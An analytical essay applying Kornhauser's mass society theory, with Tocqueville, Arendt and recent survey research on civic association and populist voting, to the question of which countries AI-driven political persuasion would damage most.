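# Does Kornhauser's theory of mass society predict which countries AI persuasion would damage most?

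## Mass society, intermediate groups and AI persuasion

Mass society theory, from political sociology, holds that people who belong to no union, church, club or party branch are easier for leaders and extremist movements to mobilise than people who belong to several. The American sociologist William Kornhauser gave the theory its most systematic form in *The Politics of Mass Society* (1959). If he was right, the harm that political chatbots do in a country should depend partly on how many unions, churches and similar groups it has and how many people are active in them.

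Suppose two voters in the same town receive the same text messages from a chatbot that imitates a candidate. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) described platforms already in use that hold personalised conversations with thousands of potential voters at once and record what each of them wants. The messages blame the established parties for the decline of the local industry and invite both voters to a rally on Saturday. The first voter is active in a union and a church. By Saturday she has mentioned the messages to a shop steward who knows the industry's figures, and to people at church who vote differently from her. The second voter has a wife, a job and some friends, but belongs to no organisation that would check the claim or take up his grievance in some other way. On Kornhauser's theory, he is more likely than she is to go to the rally. A rival body of work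 suggests that a movement may recruit the first voter through her union and church, along with a few hundred fellow members.

The union and the church are *intermediate groups*, organisations between the family and the state. To do the job Kornhauser's theory assigns them, such groups must be independent of the elite. In a pluralist society, independent groups help keep the elite within the public's reach, whereas in a totalitarian society the elite dominates the groups and they help shut the public out. A compulsory state youth league therefore adds nothing, however many members it has. Kornhauser's later encyclopedia entry, *Mass Society*, distinguishes these groups from the "mass organisation", which head office runs by administrative means and whose members have little to do with one another. A union whose members pay by direct debit and never meet would come close to this.

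By "the mass", Kornhauser meant people "not integrated into any broad social groupings, including classes", as Mennell (2017) points out in *The Social Bases of Democracy Revisited*. *Sociologist in the House* (1960), a hostile review of Kornhauser's book, wrongly took the masses to be people who own no property. By Kornhauser's definition, a well-paid consultant who has moved city four times and joined nothing is part of the mass, while a poorly paid cleaner who sits on a union branch committee is not.

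### From Tocqueville to the post-war theorists

The idea goes back at least to Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in the 1830s. In *Democracy in America*, he argued that the nobles and rich families of an aristocratic country are "natural associations" strong enough to check a ruler who abuses power. A democracy has no such families, so he saw no lasting protection against tyranny, whether by a faction or by one man, unless citizens formed associations of their own.

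Tocqueville's second volume explains why citizens might fail to combine. He thought people in a democracy tend to withdraw into a small circle of family and friends and leave the wider society to look after itself. He called this habit individualism and thought it suited a despot, who does not need his subjects' love "provided they do not love one another". The American remedy was to give people power over small local matters. A man who takes no interest in the affairs of the state will care about a proposal to run a road across the end of his estate, and in dealing with it he discovers that he needs his neighbours. Voluntary associations similarly brought together people who shared an opinion. When Tocqueville first heard that 100,000 Americans had publicly sworn off spirits, he took it for a joke. He later understood that by joining together they had become "a power seen from afar", whereas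 in France each would have petitioned the government alone.

Tocqueville's remarks on newspapers come closest to the present question. A newspaper puts one thought into a thousand minds at the same moment. Tocqueville reasoned that because it also addresses each reader as if on behalf of all the others, its influence over readers is in proportion to "their individual weakness". This is very nearly the mass society prediction, applied to a medium. But he also thought that newspapers let scattered people find one another and form associations, and he judged this benefit greater than the harm. A chatbot may not offer the same benefit. It has a newspaper's reach, but it talks with each person separately, and a private conversation does not by itself introduce one user to another.

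Tocqueville did not think associations were safe everywhere either. He wrote that Europeans tended to treat an association as a weapon, centralising it like an army, and that its members gave up their own judgement and followed orders. He attributed this partly to the lack of universal suffrage and to parties whose views were so far from the majority's that they could never hope to win it over. The rival view, that dense networks of associations can help extremists, is similar.

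Twentieth-century writers turned this worry about despots into an explanation of Hitler and Stalin. Emil Lederer, Karl Mannheim and Sigmund Neumann, all exiles from Germany, published versions of it before or during the Second World War. Hannah Arendt's *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) contains the best-known version. The political theorist Judith Shklar (1983) thought the section on mass society was the book's most popular part and also its least original, because Lederer had already given the theory its classic statement.

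Arendt used the word "masses" only for people whom no party, union, professional body or town government could organise around a common interest. Every country has them, and in ordinary times they join no party and hardly ever vote. Germany's class system broke down after the First World War, along with the parties that had represented the classes. Defeat, inflation and unemployment added to the number of people who had lost their place in society. The Nazis, and the European Communist parties after 1930, recruited among people whom every other party had given up on as too apathetic. Arendt noted that highly cultured people were particularly drawn to such movements. Their isolation made recruits useful, because in her view a movement can get total loyalty only from someone with no other ties.

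On Arendt's account, Stalin had to create in Russia the atomised society that historical circumstances had already produced for the Nazis. He liquidated one class after another, and his purges threatened everyone who knew an accused person, so friends denounced the accused to save themselves. Even playing chess for its own sake became suspect because the regime did not direct it.

Arendt did not think apathy alone could produce a totalitarian movement. She also distinguished isolation from loneliness. An isolated person has nobody to act with, though he may have plenty of company at home, while a lonely person feels deserted by everybody. Tyranny needs only isolation, but totalitarian rule also relies on loneliness. Kornhauser's theory is mainly about isolation in this political sense, so a survey that asks people how lonely they feel measures something else.

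These histories generalise from very few countries, and critics attacked the general picture early. The sociologist Edward Shils, in *The Theory of Mass Society* (1962), called it untruthful about the modern West, where he thought ordinary people were more closely attached to society's central institutions than ever before. Richard Hamilton's encyclopedia entry *Mass Society* goes further and argues that the evidence contradicts virtually all the theory's major claims. For instance, migrants to cities mostly follow family and friends, and those who arrive lonely do not stay lonely for life. Dahrendorf (1988) doubted that atomised masses existed at all and thought that totalitarianism had appealed to people caught halfway between an old order and a new one.

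Shils and Hamilton's criticism is strongest against the claim that modern life in itself leaves people atomised. The question about AI depends only on a weaker claim, that some people and countries have fewer group ties than others and that the difference matters, and their criticism leaves this open. But it does mean that nobody can assume a rich, urban country is a mass society without counting its groups. Dahrendorf's point is a bigger problem for the theory because it identifies different people as vulnerable. A man whose trade has just collapsed may be at risk even if he still goes to union meetings, while someone with a secure job who has never joined a group may not be.

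### Opinion, action and organisation

Calling the second voter "vulnerable" could mean several things. A chatbot might change what he believes or prefers, which is *persuasion* in the strict sense. It might get him to sign, give money, vote, march or join, which is *mobilisation*. This does not require a change of mind, since plenty of people agree with a cause for years without acting on it. Keeping people involved month after month is a further task, which takes money, local leaders, some way of settling quarrels and a reason to come back after a defeat. Holding one large rally requires much less of this.

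Tocqueville saw similar steps in the growth of a political association. People who share an opinion have a purely intellectual tie. Once they can meet, they can more easily plan action and hold their views more passionately. If they go on to elect delegates to a central assembly, they form "a government within the Government".

Mass society theory is chiefly about mobilisation, while much of the experimental work on chatbots measures opinion, although *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends it to action. A voter who moves a few points along a survey scale may not go to a rally, and one who goes may never attend a second. The German and Russian cases, however, concern organisations that lasted for years. Kornhauser's entry, *Mass Society*, describes mass movements as doing without existing social ties and binding each participant directly to the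 leader. His opponents dispute, among other things, whether anyone can keep a movement going on that basis.

### Who would use AI persuasion

*AI persuasion* is the use of AI systems to try to change opinions or actions, chiefly by conversation. Either a campaign or a voter may start the conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that American campaigns were experimenting with AI texting to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) reported that before the American midterm elections of November 2026, some people used chatbots to research their ballot and even to decide whom to vote for.

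The second habit gives campaigns a reason to try to influence chatbots' answers. Candidates have "more control than they realize" over those answers, Jordan Haines says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026). Haines is chief technology officer of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning organisation that encourages people to stand for office. A voter who consults a chatbot may thus receive a campaign's message without knowing that the campaign influenced the answer.

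Governments could use the same tools on their own citizens, and foreign states could use them on other people's. Companies and extremist movements also have reasons to try. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that perhaps ten billion dollars a year is already spent on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) warns that if both sides in a political contest have access to the best systems, power may pass to whoever builds and controls those systems.

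Which group ties would help depends partly on who is using AI to persuade. An active union branch might protect its members well against a foreign state's chatbot but not at all against one that the union's own leaders run.

### What counts as damage

"Damage" here means extremist mobilisation, manipulation by those in power, or the loss of the public's ability to resist either. A changed opinion is not damage in itself, because people can change their minds for good reasons, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* allows that powerful AI persuasion could do good under the right conditions.

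The post-war writers had in mind extremist mobilisation, in which people vote for, fund, join or march with a movement that would end democratic competition if it won.

Those in power can manipulate the public without a mass movement. *Polarization by Design* (2025) offers a mathematical model of an elite that pays to shift public opinion and knows that its own policy aims may change later. Such an elite does best when the public is almost evenly split, because a small push can then change the majority whenever the elite wants a different policy. As persuasion gets cheaper, a single elite drives the public towards that split faster. The result is less clear when two rival elites alternate in office, because the next government can also easily win back a divided public. The model describes an elite's incentives and is not evidence that any government has acted on them.

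The public can lose its ability to resist in less visible ways. Arendt's isolated people are powerless because they have nobody to act with, even if they see through every message they receive. Distrust can also do harm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that people who have learned to resist AI persuasion will also dismiss new ideas they ought to take seriously.

A country can suffer one kind of damage and escape another, so a state with isolated, docile citizens and no extremist party would look safe if judged only by extremist votes. Conclusions about individuals can also mislead when applied to countries. Active members of intermediate groups might each be harder to sway than an isolated voter, yet together give a movement a network it could not have built itself.

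On Kornhauser's view, the countries most at risk are those where civic life is thin, because people there have little to stop them following whoever appeals to them. On the rival view, dense associations are themselves a danger where political institutions are weak, since extremists can take over their members, meeting places and experienced organisers. Which view is right depends on whether isolated people really are easier to reach and to move, whether a lasting movement needs existing organisations, and whether a country's groups mix people of different class, religion and party or keep them apart. AI may also weaken the groups on which both views depend, which adds to the uncertainty.

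## Kornhauser's model and what it predicts about AI persuasion

Half of Kornhauser's model concerns thin civic life, and the other half concerns leaders. He built it by combining two complaints about modern politics that had usually come from opposite camps.

The older, aristocratic complaint was that modern leaders are too exposed to the public. According to Mennell, the writers Kornhauser placed in this tradition include the historian Jacob Burckhardt and the crowd psychologist Gustave Le Bon. Direct elections and a general belief that public opinion is sovereign let the masses press leaders "to conform to the transitory general will". A finance minister under that pressure cannot keep an unpopular policy in place for the three years it needs to work. Catholic opponents of the French Revolution made this complaint early on. Kornhauser writes in his encyclopedia entry, *Mass Society*, that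 liberals took it over after about 1830 and used it to judge the new order without wanting to restore the old one.

Democratic critics worried instead that leaders could more easily manipulate what the public thinks and does once the groups that hold people together break up. Mennell's example is Marx's account of the French peasants who supported Louis Napoleon. Marx compared them to a sack of potatoes because they lived in much the same way but had no means of communicating or organising.

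Kornhauser thought both camps had identified a real problem, and he turned each problem into a variable. *Accessibility* is how easily the public can directly pressure or replace elites, the people at the top of government, parties and other major institutions. *Availability* is how easily elites or movements can mobilise ordinary people, which is easier when people have few group ties. Treating each variable as high or low gives four types of society.

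| | Low availability | High availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low accessibility** | Communal | Totalitarian |
| **High accessibility** | Pluralist | Mass |

In a communal society, people have strong ties to kin, village and church, and the public has no way to reach its rulers. *Mass Society* mentions large countries of the past that contained thousands of similar villages. They were not mass societies, because people's lives centred on the village. People in a pluralist society also have strong ties, mostly to groups they chose to join, and they can vote their leaders out. In a totalitarian society, the rulers have destroyed or taken over the independent groups and closed themselves off from the public. The Soviet Union was Kornhauser's example of a highly atomised population that produced no mass movements, because the public could not reach the elite. Only a mass society combines people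 who lack strong group ties with leaders the public can reach.

The table also gives a rough account of how societies change. On Mennell's reading, communal societies become pluralist slowly, as people build up ties, while pluralist societies can decay into mass societies and mass societies into totalitarian ones. Mennell doubts that a country can go back quickly. The step from mass to totalitarian society is short, since a movement that gains power because the elite is open can then close the elite to others. Kornhauser did not think this step inevitable. According to *Mass Society*, modern technology and large numbers of unattached people make totalitarianism possible, but several other conditions must also be present.

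Kornhauser held that groups shield elites from the public, yet he classed pluralist elites, who have the most groups around them, as highly accessible. The two claims are consistent if groups change how the public reaches its leaders without making the leaders harder to remove. *Two Views of Mass Society* (1997), a reprint of the book's first chapter, warns against equating an accessible elite with a vulnerable one, because an elite's strength depends on many other things. A pluralist government may lose office at the next election, but until then it deals mainly with unions, employers and churches that can bargain and keep a promise. A government in a mass society has to deal with whichever crowd is protesting that day. Both countries may have equally free elections, so an index of democracy could easily give them the same score.

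### The three levels of a mass society

Kornhauser described the structure of a mass society at three levels: intermediate groups, families and national bodies.

The intermediate groups are weak, sometimes partly because of their size. *Mass Society* argues that modern associations tend to be specialised and nationwide, and often don't include their members' workmates or other social relations. It suggests that the modern trade union gives its members less meaning and identity than older occupational associations did, so its power may seem more arbitrary to them. People join and leave such associations as better options appear.

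Kornhauser argued that families and friends, which sociologists call primary groups, have lost their connection with the wider society. A husband and wife can comfort each other when the local mill closes, but they cannot make its owner meet them, and neither knows much more than the other about why it closed. Such families also break up more easily, because fewer institutions support them. Kornhauser did not claim that modern people lack close ties. After the Second World War, researchers found plenty of friendship and kinship in supposedly impersonal factories, armies and cities, and *Mass Society* does not dispute this.

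People whose ties are all private may then look for something larger to belong to. They often find *pseudo-community*, the entry's term for appeals that imitate fellowship without creating any. The extreme case is the Nazis' "folk community". Other examples in the entry are mass persuasion campaigns that play on themes of community, and "human relations" programmes that companies used to make workers more efficient.

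National bodies, by contrast, are strong and centralised. As they grow at the expense of intermediate groups, leaders and the public have to deal with each other directly, and each side tries to manipulate the other. Leaders in a mass society lack firm authority, so they cannot simply command. They reach people through the mass media, which *Mass Society* treats as the only way to present the same thing to a whole population at once. To do this, the media have to offer everyone the same few choices.

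### How groups protect people and leaders

In Kornhauser's theory, people are available for mass behaviour when they lack attachments to things close at hand. They respond directly to remote objects, such as a national leader or a foreign enemy. *Sociologist in the House* quotes him as calling such people's behaviour "highly unstable", which makes sense if nothing in their daily lives checks it. A union branch secretary who is busy settling a pay claim, for example, has less attention for a rally about the betrayal of the nation.

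Groups also give people a second source of information, as the union did for the first of the two voters the chatbot messaged. She may still agree with the chatbot, but she will have heard another account from someone she has reason to trust.

Her other loyalties also make her harder to recruit. If her church has many immigrant members, she cannot easily commit herself to a movement that wants to expel them, because she would have to fall out with people she sees every Sunday. A man with no such ties can join without falling out with anyone, and he may gain company by it.

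Finally, a group can do something about the grievance. If the union wins decent redundancy pay, its members have less reason to go to the rally. Without a union, the movement may be the only organisation offering to act.

Many groups offer only some of this protection. A chess club gives its members something nearby to care about, but it has no information about the mill and cannot negotiate with the owner. Anyone who tests the theory by counting associations has to decide whether a chess club should count as much as a union.

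Associations protect leaders in a different way. An association's members have to agree on a position before it can press for it, which takes time and tends to remove the more extreme demands. Its officials also expect to deal with the same ministry next year, so they have a reason to be civil. Leaders with organised supporters can withstand a brief setback. Without such support, *Mass Society* argues, they have to respond between elections to whatever anyone claims is currently popular.

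This is why the groups have to be independent of the elite. A union that the ruling party runs will repeat the party's account of why the mill closed and will not bargain against the government. It may also make its members easier to mobilise, since the party knows who they are and where they work.

An independent group can also fail to protect its members if it takes over their whole lives. Kornhauser wanted each group to have limited functions and only a partial claim on its members, which is why he needed memberships to cross-cut. Mennell connects this idea with the sociologists Georg Simmel and Lewis Coser, who argued that conflict stays milder where people's affiliations cut across one another. If all the Catholics in a town belong to a Catholic union, a Catholic football club and a Catholic party, they meet the same people in all three, so a member who wants to check a claim will hear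 the same answer in each.

In *Sociologist in the House*, Lichtheim (1960) quotes Kornhauser's fullest statement of what democracy needs. Kornhauser argued that democracy should rest on "a balance of classes and religious groups", with many independent groups that can fight for individual rights and are also willing to support a basic framework of authority. Lichtheim replied that Weimar Germany had as good a balance as any country, yet its democracy failed.

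The phrase about supporting a framework of authority could make the theory impossible to disprove. If only groups that accept democracy count as protective, a defender of the theory can exclude any association after it sides with extremists. For a fair test, researchers have to decide which groups count as protective before looking at what those groups did.

### Sudden change and the loss of groups

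Kornhauser blamed the shortage of groups mainly on sudden change. *Sociologist in the House* quotes his phrase "major discontinuities in social process". He measured these discontinuities by the rate, scope and mode of change, and discussed them in authority, community and society.

A discontinuity in authority occurs when popular rule arrives suddenly in a country that has known only autocracy. Such a country has no constitutional tradition, and mass movements may subvert the new regime. Mennell's classic example is the Weimar Republic, which old elites helped to undermine after the German monarchy fell.

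Discontinuities in community come chiefly from migration and the growth of cities. On Kornhauser's evidence, how fast a country is urbanising predicts whether its democracy is vulnerable, but how urban it already is does not. Very rapid growth, especially in its early stages, uproots many people before new associations have formed to take them in. A city that reached three million people in twenty years may not have had time to found unions, chapels and football clubs, as a city that took two centuries has. Mennell adds that rapid departures can do similar damage to the places people leave, and gives the Poujadist movement in rural France in the 1950s as an example.

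Kornhauser used "discontinuity in society" to mean rapid industrialisation that isolates people. It isolates them most when industry is confined to big cities and big factories, when employers recruit straight from the countryside, and when workers had few organisations beforehand and face severe repression if they start new ones. A country that allowed unions early could industrialise just as fast with less risk.

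Mennell applies the same reasoning to places that are losing their industry. In the 2016 referendum, areas of northern England where old industries and union solidarity had collapsed voted heavily to leave the European Union, and rust-belt states gave Donald Trump the presidency that year. These results fit the theory, but we can't tell from regional results whether the people who had lost their unions cast those votes. Many other things about these places had also changed and may explain the results.

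If Kornhauser was right that the speed of social change matters, measuring a country's civic life at only one point in time may mislead. A country whose unions and churches have emptied over the past fifteen years could be in more danger than one where they have had few members for a century and people have found other ways to manage.

### Kornhauser's evidence

In *The Politics of Mass Society*, Kornhauser drew on opinion surveys, historical and institutional studies, and some unpublished data. He compared support for communism and fascism in various countries with rates of urbanisation, industrialisation, employment, suicide and homicide, and also compared occupations and classes. He gave separate chapters to intellectuals, the marginal middle classes and isolated workers. He found that extremist movements attracted freelance intellectuals outside the universities, owners of new businesses,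 insecure farmers and small shopkeepers. They also attracted miners, fishermen, merchant seamen, dockers and lumberjacks, manual workers whose jobs keep them apart from the rest of society.

The evidence about miners and seamen is weaker than it looks. A mining village may be cut off from the rest of the country, yet everyone in it may belong to the same union and drink in the same club. If the village votes Communist, the reason could be its lack of ties to outsiders or the strength of the ties inside it. We cannot tell which from figures for whole occupations, so a rival of Kornhauser's could use the same figures to argue that close-knit groups spread extremism.

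Comparisons of places have a similar weakness. A rise in the Communist vote where cities are growing fastest does not show that lonely newcomers are responsible. In Italy, for example, over a million peasants left for the cities between 1950 and 1960. Milan alone took in more than 400,000 people, which increased its legal population by almost a quarter. The Communists advanced in the cities as the migrants arrived, as Kornhauser's theory would predict.

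But Fried (1967), in *Urbanization and Italian Politics*, concluded that most of the Communists among the migrants had probably been Communists before they left home. They had supported the party as farm labourers and still supported it after becoming construction workers, factory hands and street vendors.

Other migrants did convert, especially southerners who had voted for the Monarchists or neo-Fascists. Some of Fried's reasons support Kornhauser, because these migrants had escaped the social controls of the village and had no strong party loyalties. But Fried also says that workmates, shop stewards, and party and union activists set out to win them over, and that many newcomers joined strikes and demonstrations to fit in. So at least some of them became militants because a group had taken them in, which counts against Kornhauser.

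Kornhauser also needed a measure of extremism, and the Communist vote was an imperfect one. Lichtheim complained that Kornhauser's definition of extremism could stretch to cover national resistance movements. Fried describes the Communists in parts of Italy's rural centre and north as largely defending established local institutions, including a network of co-operatives. Votes for the party in those areas are therefore poor evidence of a wish to overthrow democracy.

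More surprisingly, Kornhauser found that political extremism and personal deviance "do not vary together", a phrase Lichtheim quotes mockingly. He measured extremism by the Communist share of the vote, and deviance by the numbers of suicides, killers and alcoholics. If extremist voting were just another symptom of general social breakdown, the two should rise and fall together. Since they do not, a researcher should not use suicide rates to measure availability. But the result is also slightly awkward for Kornhauser, because sociologists since Émile Durkheim have connected suicide with weak social ties. If weak ties caused both suicide and extremist voting, one would expect some relationship between them.

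This evidence makes the theory plausible, but it doesn't show that isolation itself led people to join movements. None of it is experimental, and researchers can rarely use it to follow the same person from isolation into a movement.

### The prediction about AI

Kornhauser wrote nothing about AI, so any prediction about it has to be reconstructed from his model. *Two Views of Mass Society* predicts that the people who mobilise others will mostly be *counter-elites*, would-be leaders outside the established ones, because counter-elites have no commitment to the social order and no place in a balance of power that would restrain them.

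Until recently, counter-elites could either broadcast the same message to everybody or send out canvassers, who could answer questions and change the subject but could each visit only a few dozen homes in an evening. With conversational AI, they can reach as many people as a broadcast does and still respond to each one individually.

AI persuasion also fits Kornhauser's account of pseudo-community. *Mass Society* lists "false personalization" among critics' complaints about modern life. A chatbot can take this much further than any campaign of the 1940s could, because it can remember a man's name and his grievance and ask about his wife. If the theory is right, people with few other ties should find this especially attractive.

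AI makes it cheaper to appeal directly to the people whom Kornhauser called available. The kind of damage this does depends on how open a country's elites are, not only on how thin its civic life is. Where elites are open, the theory predicts extremist mobilisation, because a movement that gathers enough people can put direct pressure on leaders or replace them. Where elites are closed, available people cannot get a movement going and rulers are free to use AI on them, so the theory predicts a population that is easier for its rulers to steer. Where availability is low, AI persuasion should do much less of either kind of damage.

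In statistical terms, availability and accessibility are *moderators*, characteristics that make an effect larger or smaller. Let *A* be the amount of AI persuasion in a country, *V* its availability and *C* its accessibility, with *V* and *C* running from 0 to 1. The simplest version of the prediction is then:

- extra extremist mobilisation is proportional to *A* × *V* × *C*
- extra power of rulers to steer the public is proportional to *A* × *V* × (1 − *C*)

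For a given amount of AI persuasion, a country with *V* = 0.8 and *C* = 0.9 scores 0.72 for mobilisation and 0.08 for steering. A country with equally thin civic life but a closed elite (*C* = 0.1) scores 0.08 and 0.72. One with open elites but strong groups (*V* = 0.2, *C* = 0.9) scores 0.18 and 0.02. Kornhauser gave no formula, and his argument would fit equally well with a threshold below which availability has little effect. But any version needs both variables. A study that compared extremist mobilisation with civic density alone would mix open countries with closed ones and could easily miss a real effect.

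### Four invented countries

Suppose an outside group rents the same chatbots in four imaginary countries, one for each of Kornhauser's types of society: Corrie (communal), Pellam (pluralist), Marland (mass) and Torva (totalitarian). The chatbots hold a million private conversations about the closure of textile mills, and each conversation ends with an invitation to a rally against the government.

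Corrie is a mountain kingdom with a hereditary council. Most people live among relatives and rarely think about the capital. A weaver who gets the messages mentions them to her uncle, who takes the matter to the village headman. Few people travel to the rally, and those who do have no election to influence and no minister who will see them. The theory predicts little damage of either kind. If the council ran the chatbots itself, people would still take the messages to their relatives and headmen, which would limit the council's influence too.

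Pellam has competitive elections, active unions and churches with both rich and poor members. Many people like the messages, and some raise them at branch meetings, where they learn that the union is already negotiating a retraining fund. The governing party wants union members' votes, so it adopts part of the plan. The rally goes ahead but is fairly small. Opinion about the mills may have shifted as much in Pellam as anywhere else, but the theory predicts that most of the anger will go into ordinary bargaining.

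Marland's elections are just as free, but its parties have become little more than mailing lists, and most of its unions collapsed within a decade. Anybody may vote in the party primaries, and a petition of 100,000 names can force a minister out. Here the rally is enormous. Ministers have no organised supporters to fall back on, so they give way within days, and the man behind the chatbots wins the largest party's next primary. The theory predicts the most extremist mobilisation in this case. The crowd may well desert him by the spring, since unattached people are as available to the next leader as to him, and this gives him a strong reason to close off access to the elite while he can.

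Torva already has a closed elite. One party runs the unions and appoints the bishops. The censors may block the outside group's chatbots, and if they don't, the police can break up the rally and nobody has an organisation with which to try again. The government can use its own chatbots to find out who is angry about the mills, tell each of them that a foreign power is to blame, and invite them to a government rally. *Mass Society* took totalitarian regimes' use of force as a sign that mobilisation has limits. If AI extended those limits, Torva might need fewer arrests, and an outside observer who counted political prisoners could wrongly conclude that the regime had relaxed its control.

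Real countries will fit these cells less neatly, and Kornhauser's later writing makes the ranking less certain. In *Mass Society*, he expects mass movements to attract some people who still have local ties but whose way of life is in decline, such as craftsmen and independent shopkeepers who resent big business and big government. So a weaver in a dying town in Pellam might go to the rally even though she belongs to a union, as Dahrendorf's criticism also suggests.

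The entry also suggests that movements may become less common once a mass society has drawn most people into mass parties, mass unions and elections. If so, the country at greatest risk may be one that is still losing its old groups, rather than one that lost them long ago.

### Assumptions behind the prediction

Using Kornhauser's theory about broadcasts and mass parties to make a forecast about chatbots requires five further assumptions, which he had no reason to defend.

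- *Group ties protect people in private conversation as well as against broadcasts.* When a union member hears a speech on the radio, her workmates have probably heard it too, and they may argue about it the next day. Nobody else sees her conversation with a chatbot. If she never mentions it, the shop steward has no chance to correct it, and her union helps only through what she already knows and cares about.

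- *AI persuasion reaches isolated people.* A man who belongs to nothing may be on no campaign's contact list and may ignore texts from strangers. If people who are active in groups also talk to chatbots about politics more often, they could receive most of the persuasion. Pellam might then see more of it than Marland, although its people should be better able to resist.

- *Changed minds lead to action.* A chatbot that changed opinions but got nobody out of the house would leave Marland's ministers in office. This matters less in Torva, where rulers may be content with a public that accepts what it hears and stays at home.

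- *Movements can do without existing groups.* If Kornhauser's opponents are right that direct ties to a leader are not enough, the crowd in Marland will soon go home. Pellam, with its busy unions and churches, would then be the better place to build an extremist movement, and the predicted ranking of the two countries could reverse.

- *AI leaves civic life and access to elites as they were.* The formulas increase *A* while holding *V* and *C* still. But if people start taking their grievances to a chatbot when they would once have gone to a branch meeting, availability rises. If AI makes it cheap to flood a minister's office with letters, direct pressure on the elite rises as well. Pellam would gradually turn into Marland, and a ranking based on today's membership figures would understate its risk.

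## The view that thin civic life leaves a society exposed

Kornhauser compared occupations and regions, so he could not show that the people who voted for extremists were those who belonged to no groups. Researchers can now use surveys to compare individuals. The strongest modern case for his view comes from research on voting over the past twenty-five years, most of it about populist parties.

Populist parties are only a partial stand-in for the mass movements Kornhauser had in mind. They are similar in that their leaders claim to speak for the whole people against a corrupt elite, which leaves no legitimate role for the unions, churches and clubs in between. But many populist parties compete in elections like any other party and have no plan to abolish elections.

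### Association members in Europe

Boeri, Mishra and colleagues (2021) found in *Populism and Civil Society* that members of associations were 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points less likely to vote for a populist party. They used data from the European Social Survey, which is conducted every two years, for 17 countries between 2002 and 2016. They used 135,980 observations in their main calculation, though their text gives the sample as more than 60,000. Populist parties won between 12 and 22 per cent of the vote on average, so the main estimate of 2.5 points amounts to between a ninth and a fifth of their support.

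Boeri and colleagues define "member" narrowly. The survey asked what people had done in the past 12 months to improve things in their country or stop them going wrong. Anyone who had worked in an organisation or association other than a political party or action group counted as a member, which was about 22 per cent of the sample. Just paying a subscription to a motoring club would not count. This definition suits a test of Kornhauser's theory, which is about groups whose members take part.

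The definition of a populist party suits Kornhauser's theory less well. Boeri and colleagues used experts' ratings of each party on thirteen points, including traditional values, multiculturalism and market deregulation, and classed the 29 parties that scored above 80 out of 100 as populist. These ratings describe policies, so a party could count as populist and still accept every election result.

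People who work in associations may simply be better educated or better off. To allow for this, Boeri and colleagues adjusted for sex, age, education and whether people found their income sufficient. They also compared people only with others in the same country and year, which removes the effect of anything that affected a whole country at once, such as a recession. The 2.5-point gap is the difference left after these adjustments. It is about as large as the gap between women and men, and half as large as the gap associated with a university education.

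The gap barely changed after adjusting for occupation (2.3 points) or for the fact that some people do not vote (2.7). It fell to 1.55 after adjusting for many other differences as well, including recent unemployment, trust in parties and institutions, views on immigration and right-wing ideology. If trusting people are more likely to join associations, 1.55 is the better figure because the adjustment corrects a real error. But if working in an association makes people more trusting, the adjustment removes part of the effect that Kornhauser predicted.

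An earlier draft of *Populism and Civil Society*, which also covered Latin America, estimated the gap at 2.4 to 4.2 points, so the published estimate is more cautious.

The result for unions was much weaker. Union members were only about one point less likely to vote populist, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is awkward for Kornhauser's theory, since a union is the clearest example of a group that can both check a claim and act on a grievance. One possible reason is that the survey asked only whether people belonged to a union, not whether they took part. Another is that unions sometimes help populists. Boeri and colleagues mention Argentina, where the unions helped Juan Perón consolidate his regime.

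They also tried to isolate the effect of union membership by predicting membership from the strength of British unions in the same industry. This gave a far larger gap of 7.7 points, but the margin of error ran from roughly zero to 16. The method also assumes that working in a heavily unionised industry affects votes only through the union, which is doubtful for steelworkers facing foreign competition.

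### Trump's vote in American counties

Giuliano and Wacziarg (2020), in *Who Voted for Trump?*, studied counties as well as individuals. They measured each county's social capital, the networks and habits of trust that help people act together, with an index that combines the density of associations, the number of non-profit organisations, voter turnout and the census response rate. They compared counties only within the same state and adjusted for education, income, unemployment, race, population density and lost manufacturing jobs.

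Donald Trump's vote share in a county one point higher on the index was 1.5 percentage points lower in the 2016 Republican primaries and 1.0 point lower in the general election. Counties typically differ by slightly more than one point on the index. In the general election, education and population density were each about four times as strongly linked to Trump's vote as the index was.

Giuliano and Wacziarg found the same result when they repeated the analysis with the density of associations alone, so it did not depend on turnout and census returns, which do not measure groups. They also tested trust, measured as the share of a county's residents who say that most people can be trusted, in the roughly 300 counties with data. Where that share was ten points higher, Trump's general election vote was about 0.85 points lower. In the primaries, the link with trust was too weak to distinguish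 from chance.

They then analysed two large surveys, one of 64,600 people and one of almost 147,000. People in counties with more social capital were less likely to support Trump, even after adjusting for each person's education, income, race and churchgoing. This association was weaker than the one found when comparing counties. It also relied on a measure of where respondents lived rather than what they had joined, so a man who belongs to no group but lives among busy clubs and churches counts as having high social capital. These results are therefore evidence about living near active groups, whereas Boeri and colleagues' results are about being active in one.

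Rodríguez-Pose, Lee and Lipp used almost the same index in *Golfing with Trump* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied how the Republican share of the vote changed between Mitt Romney in 2012 and Trump in 2016 in more than 3,000 counties. The swing to Trump was larger in counties that had lost jobs and people over several decades, and slightly larger in counties with more social capital. They argue that people in a close community feel a neighbour's loss as their own, and that resentment then spreads through local ties and affects how people vote.

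Both results can be true, because a county can give Trump a low share of its vote and still have swung towards him. Suppose a county with many associations gave Romney 48 per cent and Trump 53, while a county with few gave Romney 58 and Trump 61. Trump did eight points worse in the first county, as Giuliano and Wacziarg would expect. But the Republican share rose by five points there and by only three in the second county, as Rodríguez-Pose and colleagues would expect.

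The general election result is weaker support for Kornhauser than it appears, because counties with many associations may already have been less Republican than similar counties before Trump ran. If so, his low vote there would be little evidence of resistance to him in particular. The primaries are a better test because voters were choosing between Trump and other Republicans, and the link between social capital and Trump's vote was stronger there.

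The evidence in *Golfing with Trump* has a more serious weakness. Each extra point on the index was associated with only 0.2 percentage points more swing, compared with an average swing of four points. The main argument also requires decline to have produced a bigger swing where communities were strong. Rodríguez-Pose and colleagues tested for this and found no significant difference, and the small difference was in the opposite direction. Their results show that decline mattered, but they don't show that strong communities turned it into votes.

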